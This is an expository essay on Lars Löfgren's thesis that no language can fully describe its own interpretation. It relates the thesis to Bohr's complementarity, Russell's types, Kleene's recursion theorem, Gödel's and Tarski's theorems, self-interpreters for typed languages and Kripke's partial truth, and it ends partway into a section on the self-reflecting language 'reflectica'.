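# Löfgren's linguistic complementarity and the limits of self-describing systems

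## What Löfgren claimed and what he meant by language

The linguistic complementarity is the thesis that no language can completely describe, in its own sentences, how those sentences get their meaning. An English dictionary roughly illustrates the problem. It defines English words in English, and it may include an entry for "definition" and a preface on how to use the dictionary. A person who knows no English can't understand any of this, and adding more explanation in English would not help.

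Lars Löfgren (1925–2013), a Swedish cybernetician, proposed the thesis. Cybernetics began in the 1940s as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Löfgren did most of his work as a professor at Lund University, but Heinz von Foerster also invited him to his Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster is associated with second-order cybernetics, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Second-Order Cybernetics* defines as the cybernetics of systems that involve their observers, rather than systems observed from outside. The American Society for Cybernetics gave Löfgren its Wiener Gold Medal in 2008.

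Löfgren called his own contribution to this field autology, the study of self-applied situations such as describing description or observing observation. His interest in the subject predates the name. In *An axiomatic explanation of complete self-reproduction* (1968), he noted a similarity between reproducing a thing and explaining it, and asked whether anything could completely reproduce or explain itself. He concluded that ordinary logical, mathematical and biological reasoning does not settle the question, though he could give axioms for one special form of complete self-reproduction. *Unfoldment of self-reference in logic and in computer science* (1979) traces the treatment of self-reference from Bertrand Russell to the computer science of the time. "Autology" appears in the title of a paper for an Amsterdam conference in April 1981, and Löfgren's encyclopedia entry *Autology* was published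 by 1987. The phrase "linguistic complementarity" was in print by 1981, when Löfgren applied it to the logician Alfred Tarski's results in *Knowledge of evolution and evolution of knowledge*. The fuller statements of the thesis date from 1988 to 2004.

### Descriptions, interpretations and languages

In Löfgren's vocabulary, a description is a finite, fixed string that stands for something, such as a sentence, a whole theory, a program or a strand of DNA. An interpretation is what the string stands for or produces, and it need not be finite or fixed. Löfgren calls the act of interpreting the interpretation process. In *Complementarity in language* (Löfgren, 1992), this process starts from a string and either settles on an interpretation or fails to. If it fails, the string is not a description, even if it looks grammatical. A description process runs in the opposite direction, from an object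 to a string.

When people describe a language, the language they describe is the object language and the one they write in is the metalanguage. A Swedish grammar of Latin has Latin as its object language and Swedish as its metalanguage. Löfgren was interested in the case where one language fills both roles, as in a Latin grammar of Latin.

Löfgren used "language" very broadly. *Unifying foundations* (Löfgren, 2004) lists genetic language, programming languages, formal languages, the observation languages of science, an inner language of the brain and the languages people speak to one another. He grouped these together because each uses strings for communication or control. In this sense, a language needs more than a grammar. Many logicians take a language to consist of symbols and formulas, and treat meaning as something extra. Löfgren thought this approach sacrificed too much for mathematical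 clarity. He also rejected the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's division of the study of language into syntax (the expressions), semantics (the expressions and what they refer to) and pragmatics (which also includes the users). At least, he denied that anyone could make this division within the language under study. For Löfgren, a language is a whole made up of description and interpretation processes, and his thesis applies to that whole. A grammar of English written in English is therefore not a counterexample, since it relies on a reader who already understands English.

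Löfgren used the word "language" broadly enough to include genetics. In *Towards system*, Löfgren (1988) treats a strand of DNA as a sentence, because it is stable enough to serve as a string, and the organism that develops from it as its interpretation. The interpretation process consists of the cell machinery that reads the DNA and makes proteins, and the development that follows. The description process is natural selection, which sifts mutated and recombined strands of DNA by acting on organisms.

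When a virus infects a bacterium, it injects its DNA, and the bacterium's machinery transcribes the DNA and makes new copies of the virus. The DNA therefore contains enough information for its own reproduction, but only relative to machinery that the virus doesn't carry. Löfgren counts the bacterium as only partially self-reproductive too, even though it reproduces by itself, because its chromosome works as a description only inside a cell that can already interpret it. Some genes code for proteins that regulate how other genes are read, so the DNA helps set up the conditions for its own interpretation. Organisms also come to produce conditions that their ancestors found in their surroundings. In Löfgren's example, an embryo in the uterus develops at a salinity that was once a feature of its ancestors' natural environment.

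Biologists agree that DNA does nothing without a reader. The bacterium is a more demanding example, and it can be used both for and against Löfgren's thesis. If the DNA encodes much of its own reader, the thesis has to be that the description always leaves out some part of the reader.

### Four views of the thesis

By the time of *Linguistic realism and issues in quantum philosophy* (1993), Löfgren was presenting the thesis under four heads, which he called views.

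The plainest form of Löfgren's claim is incompleteness, which means that no language can completely describe its own interpretation process. In 1988 he extended this to the description process. A full account of a language needs both its sentences and the processes that connect them to what they stand for, and one cannot be reduced to the other within the language.

The view that needs the most explanation is the tension between describability and interpretability. Describability is how much the sentences of a language can cover, possibly including the workings of the language itself. Interpretability is how many of its strings have a meaning. Löfgren (1998) writes in *Phenomena of autonomy with explanations in introspective language* that one can have high interpretability by accepting low describability, and the reverse.

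Löfgren's worked example in the 1992 paper comes from set theory. Early set theorists assumed that for any condition they could write down, there is a set of all the things that meet it. Russell showed that this fails for the condition "is not a member of itself", because a set of everything that meets it would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. His solution, the theory of types, assigns every variable a level and allows "x is a member of y" only where y is one level above x. This makes Russell's condition ungrammatical. Every remaining condition does pick out a set, so a theorist can state in purely grammatical terms which strings have an interpretation. But the theory also rules out "x is a member of x", and with it some consistent theories about sets that contain themselves.

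Another repair admits these conditions, on the understanding that each one only carves a subset out of some set y that is already there:

S = {x : P(x) and x ∈ y}

More strings now have meanings, but the rule that assigns those meanings depends on y, which it does not describe. Löfgren gives no unit of measurement for either side of this trade-off. In 1992, "more" means only that the process succeeds for additional strings or objects, so the tension is a qualitative pattern that one can recognise across cases.

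His third view is that self-reference is acceptable in itself but always partial. His example from 1988, "this sentence contains precisely fortyfive letters", is about itself and, as a count confirms, true, but it leaves out how to read it. His paper *On the partiality of self-reference* (1990) generalises the point to every consistent form of self-reference.

Partiality comes in degrees, which Löfgren illustrates with a series of programs:

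- One program computes a code number that stands for itself.
- A better one produces its own list of instructions, and so also covers the step of decoding the number.
- The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a universal constructor, a machine that can build other machines from parts. With its help a program could produce the very machine structure that runs it.

The remaining step is from the structure to its behaviour. On Löfgren's account, no self-description fully describes that step, so at some point one has to run the machine.

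Non-detachability, the last of the four, concerns the describer. Scientists usually write as if their ideas did not depend on the language they use. This does no harm in classical physics, because its subject matter contains no language. But someone who studies language cannot stand outside it and has to use language to think about it, which Löfgren called the autological predicament. *Shadows of language in physics and cybernetics* (Löfgren, 1996) opens with the physicist Niels Bohr's reply to someone who had objected that reality lies beneath language. Bohr said that we are "suspended in language" and cannot tell up from down.

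The 1996 paper calls the four views equivalent. They are clearly related, but some commit Löfgren to more than others. A single language with a full account of its own interpretation would refute the incompleteness or partiality view. It is hard to see what would count against non-detachability, since anyone presenting the evidence would need a language to do so.

### Stepping outside a language

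The thesis rules out a complete description from inside a language, but someone may still be able to give one from outside, in a metalanguage with greater powers of description. Löfgren calls the complementarity transcendable where such a metalanguage is available and non-transcendable where none can exist. For example, a programmer who cannot fully describe the work of programming within the programming language may develop a metalanguage to do so. Löfgren relied on Tarski's results for the formal languages of logic. In cases like these, interpretation can be fully described in another language, though the thesis applies to that language too.

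It is less clear that complementarity holds for natural language, because people use it to describe all other languages and it has an unusually large capacity to describe itself. Löfgren argued in 1996 that we study complementarity in simpler languages and infer by induction that our own has it too. This gives us no reason to suppose that natural language has a metalanguage, or that one will ever evolve. Languages do grow, and Löfgren allowed in 2004 that people may later share a language with more capacity than the present one. They would then be in the same position with their language as we are with ours.

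### The debt to Niels Bohr

The philosopher Henri Bergson had written of complementarity as early as 1907, but Löfgren modelled his usage on that of Bohr, who brought the word into quantum physics in a lecture at Como in 1927. Bohr reasoned that defining the state of a physical system requires assuming that nothing outside disturbs it, whereas observing the system requires letting it interact with a measuring instrument. In atomic processes that interaction is not negligible, so physicists must weigh definition against observation. Löfgren called this Bohr's primary view, and the tension he himself proposed between describability and interpretability has the same structure.

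Löfgren distinguished linguistic complementarity from other uses of the word "complementarity". Bohr later called whole experimental situations complementary, such as a bubble chamber, where an electron appears as a particle, and an interference experiment, where it appears as a wave. Wolfgang Pauli used the term for pairs of quantities like position and momentum, but Löfgren thought physicists already had good mathematical names for that relation.

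Löfgren also claimed that Bohr's primary view is a special case of the linguistic complementarity. Defining is one way of describing, and he argued that measuring is one way of interpreting, because in physics a measurement settles whether a sentence is true. He added the idea of transcendability to Bohr's view. If a complementarity holds only relative to one language, a physical theory that is incomplete in that language may not be absolutely incomplete. The reduction depends heavily on treating measurement as interpretation. Bohr's tension arises from a physical interaction with the object, and reading a sentence does not ordinarily disturb what the sentence is about, so the two complementarities may be alike only in structure.

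Löfgren applied the same step to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics. Unlike classical physicists, quantum physicists cannot leave their instruments out of the theory, because measurement is one of the physical processes it covers. Von Neumann's version of the theory has two rules: an unobserved system changes strictly causally, and a measured system changes non-causally, to one of several outcomes with definite probabilities. But a system together with its measuring apparatus is a larger quantum system, which changes causally until a second apparatus measures it, and so on until somebody reads a meter. Von Neumann argued that one may draw the line between observed and observer anywhere along this chain without affecting the result. Löfgren explained the regress by linguistic complementarity. In his view, measurement gives the theory's symbols their interpretation, so a physicist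 who describes measurement within quantum mechanics is using the theory to describe its own interpretation, which can succeed only in part. He saw no need to bring in the observer's consciousness, as some physicists had. He called this a qualitative resolution and left aside the detailed study of quantum mechanical languages as "a large and difficult topic".

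## Why Löfgren thought a language cannot fully describe how it is interpreted

Löfgren gave three main arguments for his thesis. The broadest starts from what a language must be like for people, cells or machines to use it. The other two come from set theory and the theory of computation, where he could work with exact definitions.

### Finite descriptions of infinite things

Löfgren held that descriptions must be finite and fixed for people to communicate with them, even when the things they describe are not. The sentence "The river flows to the sea" has six words and stays the same while the river moves. The phrase "the odd numbers" is short but describes an infinite set.

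In 1988 Löfgren asked how something constant can describe change, and how something finite can describe an infinity. His answer was that interpretation draws on "undescribed, generative properties of the interpreter". In steps, the argument runs:

1. Every description is finite and fixed.
2. What it describes may be infinite or changing.
3. Anyone who interprets it must therefore use abilities that it leaves undescribed.
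4. A complete description of the interpretation process would describe all of those abilities.
5. Nothing can be both described and undescribed, so a language contains no such description.

In 1992 Löfgren held that the contrast between descriptions and interpretations is enough to make every language complementary, at least in a crude sense. Löfgren still based the general thesis on this argument in 1996.

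His best illustration is the axiom of infinity, the axiom with which set theorists introduce an infinite set. It states that there is a set w such that

∅ ∈ w, and if x ∈ w then x ∪ {x} ∈ w

Here ∅ is the empty set, and x ∪ {x} is x with itself added as a member. To see that w is infinite, a reader starts with ∅, goes on to {∅} and then {∅, {∅}}, and notices that the series never stops. But this last step uses induction, which takes the infinite series of whole numbers for granted. So the reader must already assume an infinite series to see that the axiom describes an infinite set.

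Löfgren had approached the same circle in 1966 by counting how many yes-or-no properties it takes to tell the members of a set apart. Three properties are enough for eight things, because three answers can combine in eight ways. In general, k properties separate at most 2^k things, so separating all the whole numbers takes infinitely many properties, as many as there are whole numbers. Löfgren called such a set inexplicable, because the list of properties that explains it is as large as the set itself. There are more real numbers than whole numbers, but the real numbers are not inexplicable in this sense, because a list of properties no longer than the list of whole numbers can separate them all.

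Löfgren took another example from logic. Someone who accepts "A" and "if A then B" may write down "B". A logician could add this rule to the theory as an axiom, but the axiom is only another sentence, and someone still has to take the step to "B". Löfgren credited the point to Bertrand Russell, by way of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, and concluded that a rule of inference always remains partly a real process.

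The general argument is flawed because it uses "undescribed" in two senses. In step 3, it means that the sentence being read leaves out an ability. Step 5 requires the much stronger claim that no sentence of the language describes that ability. "The river flows to the sea" does not mention that English runs from left to right, but another English sentence can. A reader can also use an ability while reading a description of it, since "English runs from left to right" must itself be read from left to right.

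Löfgren could reply that all these extra sentences add up to one long description, which is also finite and must leave out something its reader needs. But this assumes what the argument was supposed to establish. The claim is obvious for a sentence about a river, but it needs a separate argument for a text whose whole subject is interpretation. It is also possible that every text leaves something out, but a longer text always describes what is missing. In that case no text would be complete, yet every feature of the language would eventually be described.

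The contrast between finite and infinite doesn't complete the argument either. A finite rule such as "start at 1 and keep adding 1" has unlimited results but still fits into a finite text. So if the rules for interpreting a language are finite, having endless consequences doesn't prevent them from being written down.

It does follow, more modestly, that no text can take the place of a reader. With the axiom of infinity, set theorists can state and prove induction within set theory, but they still cannot pin down what their axioms are about. By a theorem of Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem, a set theory of the usual kind that has one infinite interpretation has others of different infinite sizes. In 1925 von Neumann gave this as a reason for reservations about set theory as a whole. The theorem is good evidence that sentences can leave their interpretation open, though it concerns one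 family of formal languages and its proof does not depend on Löfgren's five steps.

### A set that the language cannot describe

In his second argument, Löfgren returned to the rule that forms a subset S = {x : P(x) and x ∈ y} from an existing set y. He asked what happens if y is as large as the language allows.

Let U be the set of all the sets that the language can interpret, meaning every set that some string of the language succeeds in describing. U is not especially large. A language has no more strings than there are whole numbers, so U has no more members than that. Now suppose that the language can describe U itself. The carving rule then allows a theorist to pick out the members of U that do not contain themselves:

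z = {x : x ∉ x and x ∈ U}

The rule guarantees that z is a set, and the line above describes it, so z ought to be in U. Two short steps show that it is not:

- Suppose z is a member of itself. Then it meets the condition for membership, which includes not being a member of itself. This is a contradiction, so z is not a member of itself.
- Suppose z is in U. It is also not a member of itself, so it meets both parts of the condition and is therefore a member of itself. The previous step has excluded this, so z is not in U.

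U was supposed to contain every set that the language can describe, but it does not contain z. Giving up the assumption that the language can describe U removes the contradiction, because the line that defines z then no longer describes anything. U may still exist, and a mathematician with a stronger language may be able to discuss it.

The reasoning is sound, and it closely resembles the usual proof that there is no set of all sets. It applies to any language that has the carving rule and allows the condition "x is not a member of itself". Some set theories lack that combination. In 1937 the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a looser version of Russell's levels, in which variables have no fixed level but a condition is allowed only if one could assign levels that fit. "x ∉ x" is not allowed, because x would need two levels at once. In Quine's system z therefore cannot be formed, and there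 is a set of all sets, which contains itself. Löfgren could call this an example of the trade-off, since Quine gives up many conditions and gains a description of the whole. But it also means that the result for U comes from one way of building a language, and other ways avoid it.

A further limit matters more for the thesis. The thesis is about the interpretation process, whereas U is the collection of everything that process yields. A language might lack a description of U and still contain an account of how each string gets its set, just as a teacher can explain how to multiply without having a list of all the products. Whether a language can contain such an account is closer to the question about truth that Tarski answered.

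It is also unclear how to apply the argument to English. Doing so would require an exact account of which English phrases succeed in describing something, and a rule that produces a new object from any condition on the old ones. English has many paradoxes, but it has neither such an account nor such a rule.

### A program that prints its own text

Löfgren's third argument concerns how far a description can describe itself. He began with a difficulty about notation. If f(a) = b means that a refers to b through f, then self-reference could be written as f(a) = a, f(a) = f, or even f(f) = f. Mathematicians usually define a function as a pairing between two collections fixed beforehand, so a function cannot be one of the items it pairs. Löfgren preferred the approach of the logician Alonzo Church, who started from a rule and let it apply to whatever it works on. Programs behave this way too,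 so a program that counts the characters in a file can count those in its own code.

The main tool is the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s and Löfgren was already using in 1979. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, states it for Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers. For any task that starts from the text of a program, the theorem guarantees that some program performs that task on its own text. A programmer can therefore write any program to use its own text without creating a circular definition.

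Fenner proves this with a program that builds other programs. Given the text of some program M, the builder writes a new program with two steps:

1. Run M on M's own text, and call the result r.
2. Perform the task on r.

If the builder is given its own text as M, it writes a program, R, that first runs the builder on the builder's text. This is the same computation that produced R, so its result r is the text of R. In its second step, R performs the task on its own text.

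The simplest task is to print the text. Fenner points out that the theorem also holds for ordinary programming languages, including Python, where 31 characters are enough:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The code before the second semicolon stores a template under the name s. In the template, %r marks where a quoted copy of some text goes, and %% stands for a single percent sign. The code after that semicolon fills the template with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which matches the program character for character.

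Löfgren used programs like this one to divide interpretation into stages, which he wrote as

f → q → F → [f]

- f is the program's code number. A computer stores the 31 characters as a row of digits, which one can read as a single large number.
- q is the list of instructions that one gets by decoding f. For a Turing machine, each instruction has four parts: the current state, the symbol that the machine reads, what it does, and its next state.
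- F is the machine that the instructions specify. In the Python case, this is roughly a computer with Python installed and the program loaded.
- [f] is the behaviour, which here consists of printing 31 characters and stopping.

Löfgren's series of increasingly full self-descriptions moves through these stages. Kleene's theorem provides the first program, which outputs its own f for any input. Löfgren wrote this as [f]x ↓ f. Von Neumann's universal constructor extends the series to F. Self-description cannot fully capture the step from F to [f] because that step needs, in Löfgren's words, "an undescribed complementary access to a reality" in which machines simply run.

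The Python program fits this pattern. It prints its own text only under rules that the text does not contain, such as those for %r and %%. If Python printed %% as two percent signs, the same 31-character program would print 32 characters, and the output would no longer be a copy.

A longer program could contain the rules of Python, however. Programmers can write them in Python, as a self-interpreter, and a program can print them together with its own text. A computer would still have to run the printed rules. So the example supports Löfgren's claim that something always has to run the rules, but it doesn't establish that any of them must stay undescribed.

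The recursion theorem does not establish this either. It guarantees that certain self-descriptions exist and sets no upper limit on them. Löfgren used two forms of it in *On the partiality of self-reference* to examine how partial self-reference is, but the claim that it must always be partial comes from the linguistic complementarity. Fenner uses the same theorem to answer people who think that machines cannot be self-aware. Self-awareness in this sense means having one's own text, the first rung of Löfgren's ladder.

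How much the last rung matters depends on what it means to include the behaviour. If a program had to output the running itself, it would fail because a description of a process is not the process, which has nothing to do with self-reference. If a description of the behaviour is enough, the Python program is an easy case, because "it prints these 31 characters and stops" describes what it does.

Other programs are much harder to describe. Löfgren relied on von Neumann's thesis that the structure of a very complex system is easier to describe than its behaviour. The recursion theorem makes the difficulty precise. Suppose a program D could always determine whether a given program will accept a given input. Fenner constructs a program that runs D on its own code and input and then does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about it. Simulation doesn't help in general. A program that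 tries to predict its own behaviour by running a copy of itself on the same input never finishes, because each copy starts another.

These limits on prediction are not quite the ones Löfgren needed, because no program in any other language could do the job of D either. If a limit concerns what a language can describe about itself, a stronger language should sometimes be able to overcome it, as he believed was true of programming languages.

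### The exchange with Francis Heylighen

Francis Heylighen, a systems researcher at the Free University of Brussels, was a serious critic of Löfgren's thesis. In *A Structural Language for the Foundations of Physics*, Heylighen (1990) had proposed a new language to replace the usual talk of things and their properties. Its only elements are arrows, which stand for elementary processes. An arrow has no meaning of its own and is identified only by the arrows that lead into and out of it, so two arrows with the same connections are the same arrow. The definitions are circular, as when a dictionary defines two words by each other. Heylighen called this bootstrapping. He used arrows to reconstruct parts of the geometry of space and time, and he hoped to do the same for observation in quantum mechanics.

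Löfgren criticised the proposal in a letter to the *International Journal of General Systems* in 1992, and Heylighen replied in the same issue. According to the reply, Löfgren's main point was that the linguistic complementarity applies to every language, including one that replaces things and properties with a network of arrows. The new language therefore could not give a more complete picture of quantum observation than Bohr's complementarity had. Löfgren also doubted that Heylighen's system was a language at all, because Heylighen had called its descriptions dynamic and had not required them to be finite. People cannot communicate with a description that changes before the reader has finished with it.

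In *From Complementarity to Bootstrapping of Distinctions*, Heylighen agreed with Löfgren that no description is ever complete and that nobody can fully detach a language from what it describes. But he objected to complementarity as an explanation. Löfgren first divides language into descriptions and interpretations, then concludes that language cannot be divided. Heylighen took this to mean that something was wrong with the original division. He worried that people would mistake the result for a deep truth and stop analysing.

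Heylighen gave relativity theory as an example of a better response. Observers who move at different speeds can disagree about whether a distant event lies in the past or the future. Physicists found a distinction on which all observers agree instead of declaring past and future complementary. The distinction is whether a signal no faster than light could pass between two events. Heylighen expected Löfgren to answer that a suitable metalanguage happens to exist in this case but may not exist in others. Heylighen himself thought one is always possible, as long as it can describe how distinctions change.

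Löfgren has a good defence against the charge that he divided a language he called indivisible. He claimed only that a language cannot be fully divided within itself, and he divided it from outside, in a metalanguage. The defence is weaker for natural language, because he had no metalanguage for it and had to describe the two parts in the same language that he said could not fully describe them. He accepted the consequence, writing that a complete description of complementarity is also impossible. His position is consistent, but it leaves the thesis least exact for natural language, which people care about most.

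Heylighen also complained that the idea lacked the formal clarity and concrete illustrations of a well-established theory. The complaint about illustrations seems too harsh, given the set theory and the ladder of programs. The complaint about clarity is fair, because although the result about U and the recursion theorem are both exact, no theorem of Löfgren's combines them into a single result about all languages.

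Heylighen instead proposed a language that can always grow. Any description in it is unfinished, but users can keep adding arrows, and each addition improves their understanding. He responded to the worry about changing descriptions by saying that users can record the changes and that the rules for making them stay fixed. He also accepted that every practical description is finite at any given moment. This largely meets Löfgren's conditions, because users again share a finite and stable text.

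They still disagreed about whether some things can never be described. Löfgren had concluded from his finite-description argument that "not all of reality can be described". Heylighen held that there are "no phenomena that in principle evade description", even though no single description covers them all. Löfgren's argument does not refute this, because it does not rule out an endless series of descriptions, each supplying what the last left out.

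But Heylighen had not shown that such a series exists. He expected the structural language to become its own metalanguage and describe how its own distinctions arise, and he compared this to the way computer scientists get better compilers by applying program-transforming tools to the tools themselves. In 1990 he conceded that he had yet to start on the descriptions of observation, and that he could define the arrows only in a traditional metalanguage, set theory. In 1992 he admitted that the self-describing part was "not implemented yet". He had a few rules for making distinctions and some applications to space-time, causality and particles, and he suggested that "protolanguage" might be a more modest name for the language.

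## What the theorems of Gödel and Tarski support

Löfgren also drew support from theorems about formal languages that Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s. These are exact results about what a language can define about itself and what a theory can prove about itself. They all depend on a method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.

### Sentences about themselves

Löfgren's sentence "this sentence contains precisely fortyfive letters" refers to itself through the word "this". Löfgren noted that such words are hard to explain in a text, because they work by pointing at something, which happens outside the text. Formal languages have no such word, and the diagonal lemma shows that they don't need one for self-reference.

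The lemma is about a theory T, which consists of axioms and rules of proof in a language that can express basic arithmetic. Logicians give every formula a code number, so that a statement about numbers can also serve as a statement about formulas. If ⌜A⌝ is the code number of A, then for every formula W(x) there is a sentence A for which T proves

A ↔ W(⌜A⌝)

The sentence A holds exactly when A itself has the property W. To construct A, let s(n) be the code number of the sentence obtained by taking the formula with code number n and putting n in place of its free variable. The formula W(s(x)) has a code number, say m. Putting m in place of x gives A, the sentence W(s(m)), whose code number is s(m).

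English allows a similar construction. Serény, in *Gödel, Tarski, Church, and the Liar*, discusses a pattern of Quine's in which a phrase follows its own quotation. It gives sentences like this one:

"yields a sentence of one hundred forty-two letters when appended to its own quotation" yields a sentence of one hundred forty-two letters when appended to its own quotation.

The sentence does have 142 letters, and it refers to itself without using "this".

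The logician Smorynski traced the history of the diagonal lemma. He found a single instance of it in Gödel's 1931 paper and the general version in a 1939 paper by J. Barkley Rosser. Kleene had published its counterpart for programs, the recursion theorem, in 1938.

### Truth and proof

Tarski's theorem follows in a few lines. Suppose the language of T has a formula Tr(x) that means "x is the code number of a true sentence". At the least, T should then prove, for every sentence A,

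Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A

Logicians call this requirement Convention T. Applying the diagonal lemma to "not Tr(x)" gives a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ not Tr(⌜L⌝)

But Convention T also gives Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. Together these yield L ↔ not L, so T is inconsistent. A consistent theory of this kind therefore has no formula that defines truth for its own language. Tarski also showed that a suitable metalanguage can define truth for the object language. L is a formal version of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) traces to the fourth century BC.

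Gödel's theorems concern proof. A proof is a finite list of formulas, and a machine can check each step, so the language of T can define "x is the code number of a provable sentence". Call this formula Pr(x). The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ not Pr(⌜G⌝)

Löfgren's version of the argument assumes that T proves Pr(⌜A⌝) exactly when it proves A. If T proved G, it would prove both Pr(⌜G⌝) and the negation of Pr(⌜G⌝). If T disproved G, it would prove Pr(⌜G⌝), and therefore G. So if T is consistent, it can neither prove nor disprove G.

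The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states the first theorem as follows: for any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic, there are statements it can neither prove nor disprove. By the second theorem, no such system can prove its own consistency. A theory that took every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would leave nothing undecided, but it would not be a formal system, because no mechanical procedure could recognise its axioms.

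Tarski's theorem matches Löfgren's thesis more closely than Gödel's theorems do. The language of T can state that T is consistent, even though T cannot prove it. Gödel's theorems therefore leave the language able to describe much about itself, and their proofs depend on that ability. Tarski's theorem shows that the language cannot express the truth of its own sentences, and truth is a large part of what Löfgren meant by interpretation. The theorem also supports his idea that people can sometimes overcome the limit in a metalanguage.

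Even so, arithmetic can define truth for many of its own sentences. Logicians rank the sentences of arithmetic by how many times they alternate between "for every number" and "there is a number". For any fixed number of alternations, arithmetic can define truth for all sentences with at most that many. The definition itself has more alternations, but another definition covers sentences at that level too. These definitions form the kind of series that Heylighen hoped for. Every sentence of arithmetic falls under at least one of them, though no single definition covers them all.

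### A hypothesis about all languages

In 1988 Löfgren presented his thesis as a hypothesis that the theorems support, not as a consequence of them. Some writers had compared Bohr's views on quantum physics with Gödel's theorems. Others objected that Gödel's results concern mathematical objects and have no bearing on how people reason. Löfgren agreed that the comparison needed a link, something like a law of nature, and offered linguistic complementarity as that link. He said that such laws may have very little hypothetical content.

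Löfgren was more confident by 1996, when he wrote that the only thing we can say "for sure" is that every language is complementary. His argument from finite descriptions does not establish that, so his more cautious wording of 1988 is easier to defend.

The 1988 paper also discusses the Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that Turing machines can compute whatever a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Löfgren quotes a warning from the logician Emil Post, who thought that turning this hypothesis into a definition would blind people to the need to keep testing it. The warning applies to Löfgren's own thesis. He claimed that his thesis holds for every language "that can naturally be considered a language", and later doubted whether Heylighen's network of arrows was a language. If a system's success at describing itself were a reason to deny that it is a language, nothing could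 count against the thesis.

The theorems do not apply to DNA. Tarski's proof requires sentences that are true or false, a way to negate them and a way to refer to them. A gene may or may not produce a protein, but it is not true or false, so a genetic language has no truth to define. No strand of DNA is the negation of another, either.

For genetics Löfgren relied partly on an analogy. Douglas Hofstadter had compared a virus to a Henkin sentence, a sentence H for which T proves

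H ↔ Pr(⌜H⌝)

The logician Leon Henkin asked whether such a sentence is provable, and Martin Löb showed that it is. Löfgren derived the answer from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose T does not prove H. Then adding "not H" to T as an axiom causes no contradiction.
2. "Not H" amounts to "T does not prove H", which is equivalent to "T with the axiom 'not H' is consistent".
3. The enlarged theory would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So T proves H.

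Someone who knows what H means can thus work out that it is provable, much as a bacterium can make a new virus from the virus's DNA. Robert Solovay later found Henkin sentences that also describe their own proofs. Löfgren replied that one can always ask for the description to include further properties. The virus analogy is reasonable as a comparison of two kinds of self-reproduction, but it gives no reason to think that DNA must leave part of its reader undescribed.

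Löfgren also argued that von Neumann's thesis about structure and behaviour follows from the linguistic complementarity and fits what biologists know about genes. This supports the linguistic complementarity only weakly, because a biologist can accept von Neumann's thesis without accepting Löfgren's.

Natural language comes closer to meeting Tarski's conditions. English has negation, ways to refer to its own sentences, and the word "true". But it has no fixed list of axioms, so nobody can prove a theorem about it as Tarski did for formal languages. The liar sentence shows that English speakers cannot keep all their ordinary assumptions about truth, but Tarski's theorem doesn't settle which to give up. Speakers might decide that some sentences are neither true nor false, or that "true" does not always obey Convention T.

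### Programs that run their own language

Programming languages are a better test because a computer interprets them by exact rules. Programmers also routinely write self-interpreters, which are programs that can run any program written in the same language as themselves.

A universal Turing machine takes the code of any Turing machine, together with an input, and does what that machine would do. Löfgren thought it remarkable that a single computable function could cover all the computable functions. By comparison, the general formula for polynomials is not itself a polynomial, because it has a variable as an exponent. He found all the ingredients of a language in the universal machine.

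Löfgren placed the incompleteness of programming languages mainly in the description process. Programmers often have only partial knowledge of what they want a program to do, and no program fully describes how they arrive at it. This claim about programming is reasonable, but it means that a programming language can fully describe its own rules of interpretation, which Löfgren said no language could do.

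A language can contain its own interpreter if some of its programs never produce a result. Let u(p, x) be the result of running program p on input x, and let d be a program that takes x and computes u(x, x) + 1. If d finished when run on its own code, its result would have to be one more than itself. Instead, d never finishes on that input, so this diagonal argument does not rule out a self-interpreter.

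Some languages guarantee that every program finishes. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, explain that, by the diagonal argument, no computable function that always gives a result can interpret all such functions. Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, constructed a self-interpreter for F-omega, a small language of this kind, although computer scientists had widely concluded from the diagonal argument that such languages could not have one. Every expression in F-omega has a type, which limits how programmers can combine it with others. The diagonal program has to use the same expression both as a program and as that program's input, and the type rules can exclude this.

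The importance of this result depends on what one expects of an interpreter. Brown and Palsberg's interpreter recovers a program from its coded representation. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, showed that under their definition, practically any language of this kind has a self-interpreter if it can encode numbers and pairs. He said his example abused the definition and asked for a better one.

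Ding and Zhang considered an interpreter more like those in everyday use. It accepts any code, checks the types itself, and returns either the code of the result or an error. If the language also has a function for joining two pieces of code, the diagonal argument again shows that F-omega cannot contain such an interpreter. In Brown and Palsberg's version, the type checking takes place outside the interpreter.

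These results fit Löfgren's proposed tension between describability and interpretability better than they fit his incompleteness claim. Python can describe its own interpretation, but some Python programs never produce a result. Every F-omega program produces a result, but an F-omega interpreter that also checks types cannot be written in F-omega.

### Sentences without a truth value

A similar trade-off appears with truth. In 1975 the philosopher Saul Kripke described languages that contain their own truth predicate but leave some sentences without a truth value. He built up the meaning of "true" in stages. "Snow is white" is true because of the colour of snow, so "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true at the next stage, and so on. Eventually the stages stop changing, and any sentence A then has the same status as "A is true". The liar sentence never gets a truth value. Assigning probabilities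 to sentences is another way to loosen Tarski's conditions.

Löfgren replied that a formal theory can express this partial truth predicate but cannot express its domain, meaning the collection of sentences that it covers. He was right about languages of Kripke's kind, as another version of the liar shows:

"This sentence is either false or has no truth value."

The sentence "This sentence is false or has no truth value" leads to a contradiction. If it is false or has no truth value, it describes itself correctly and should be true. If it is true, it must be false or have no truth value. To avoid the paradox, the language must lack a way to express "has no truth value" for all its sentences. Someone explaining Kripke's theory can use the phrase, but only in a metalanguage.

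Patrakeev's *A Self-Reflecting Formal Language* (2024) goes further than a truth predicate. It presents "reflectica", a language meant to describe its own syntax and interpretation. Its expressions stand for strings of symbols, including other expressions of reflectica. One symbol means "the value of", so a formula can state what another expression stands for. Another symbol lets a formula declare a rule of the language, and adding that formula as an axiom makes reflectica follow the rule.

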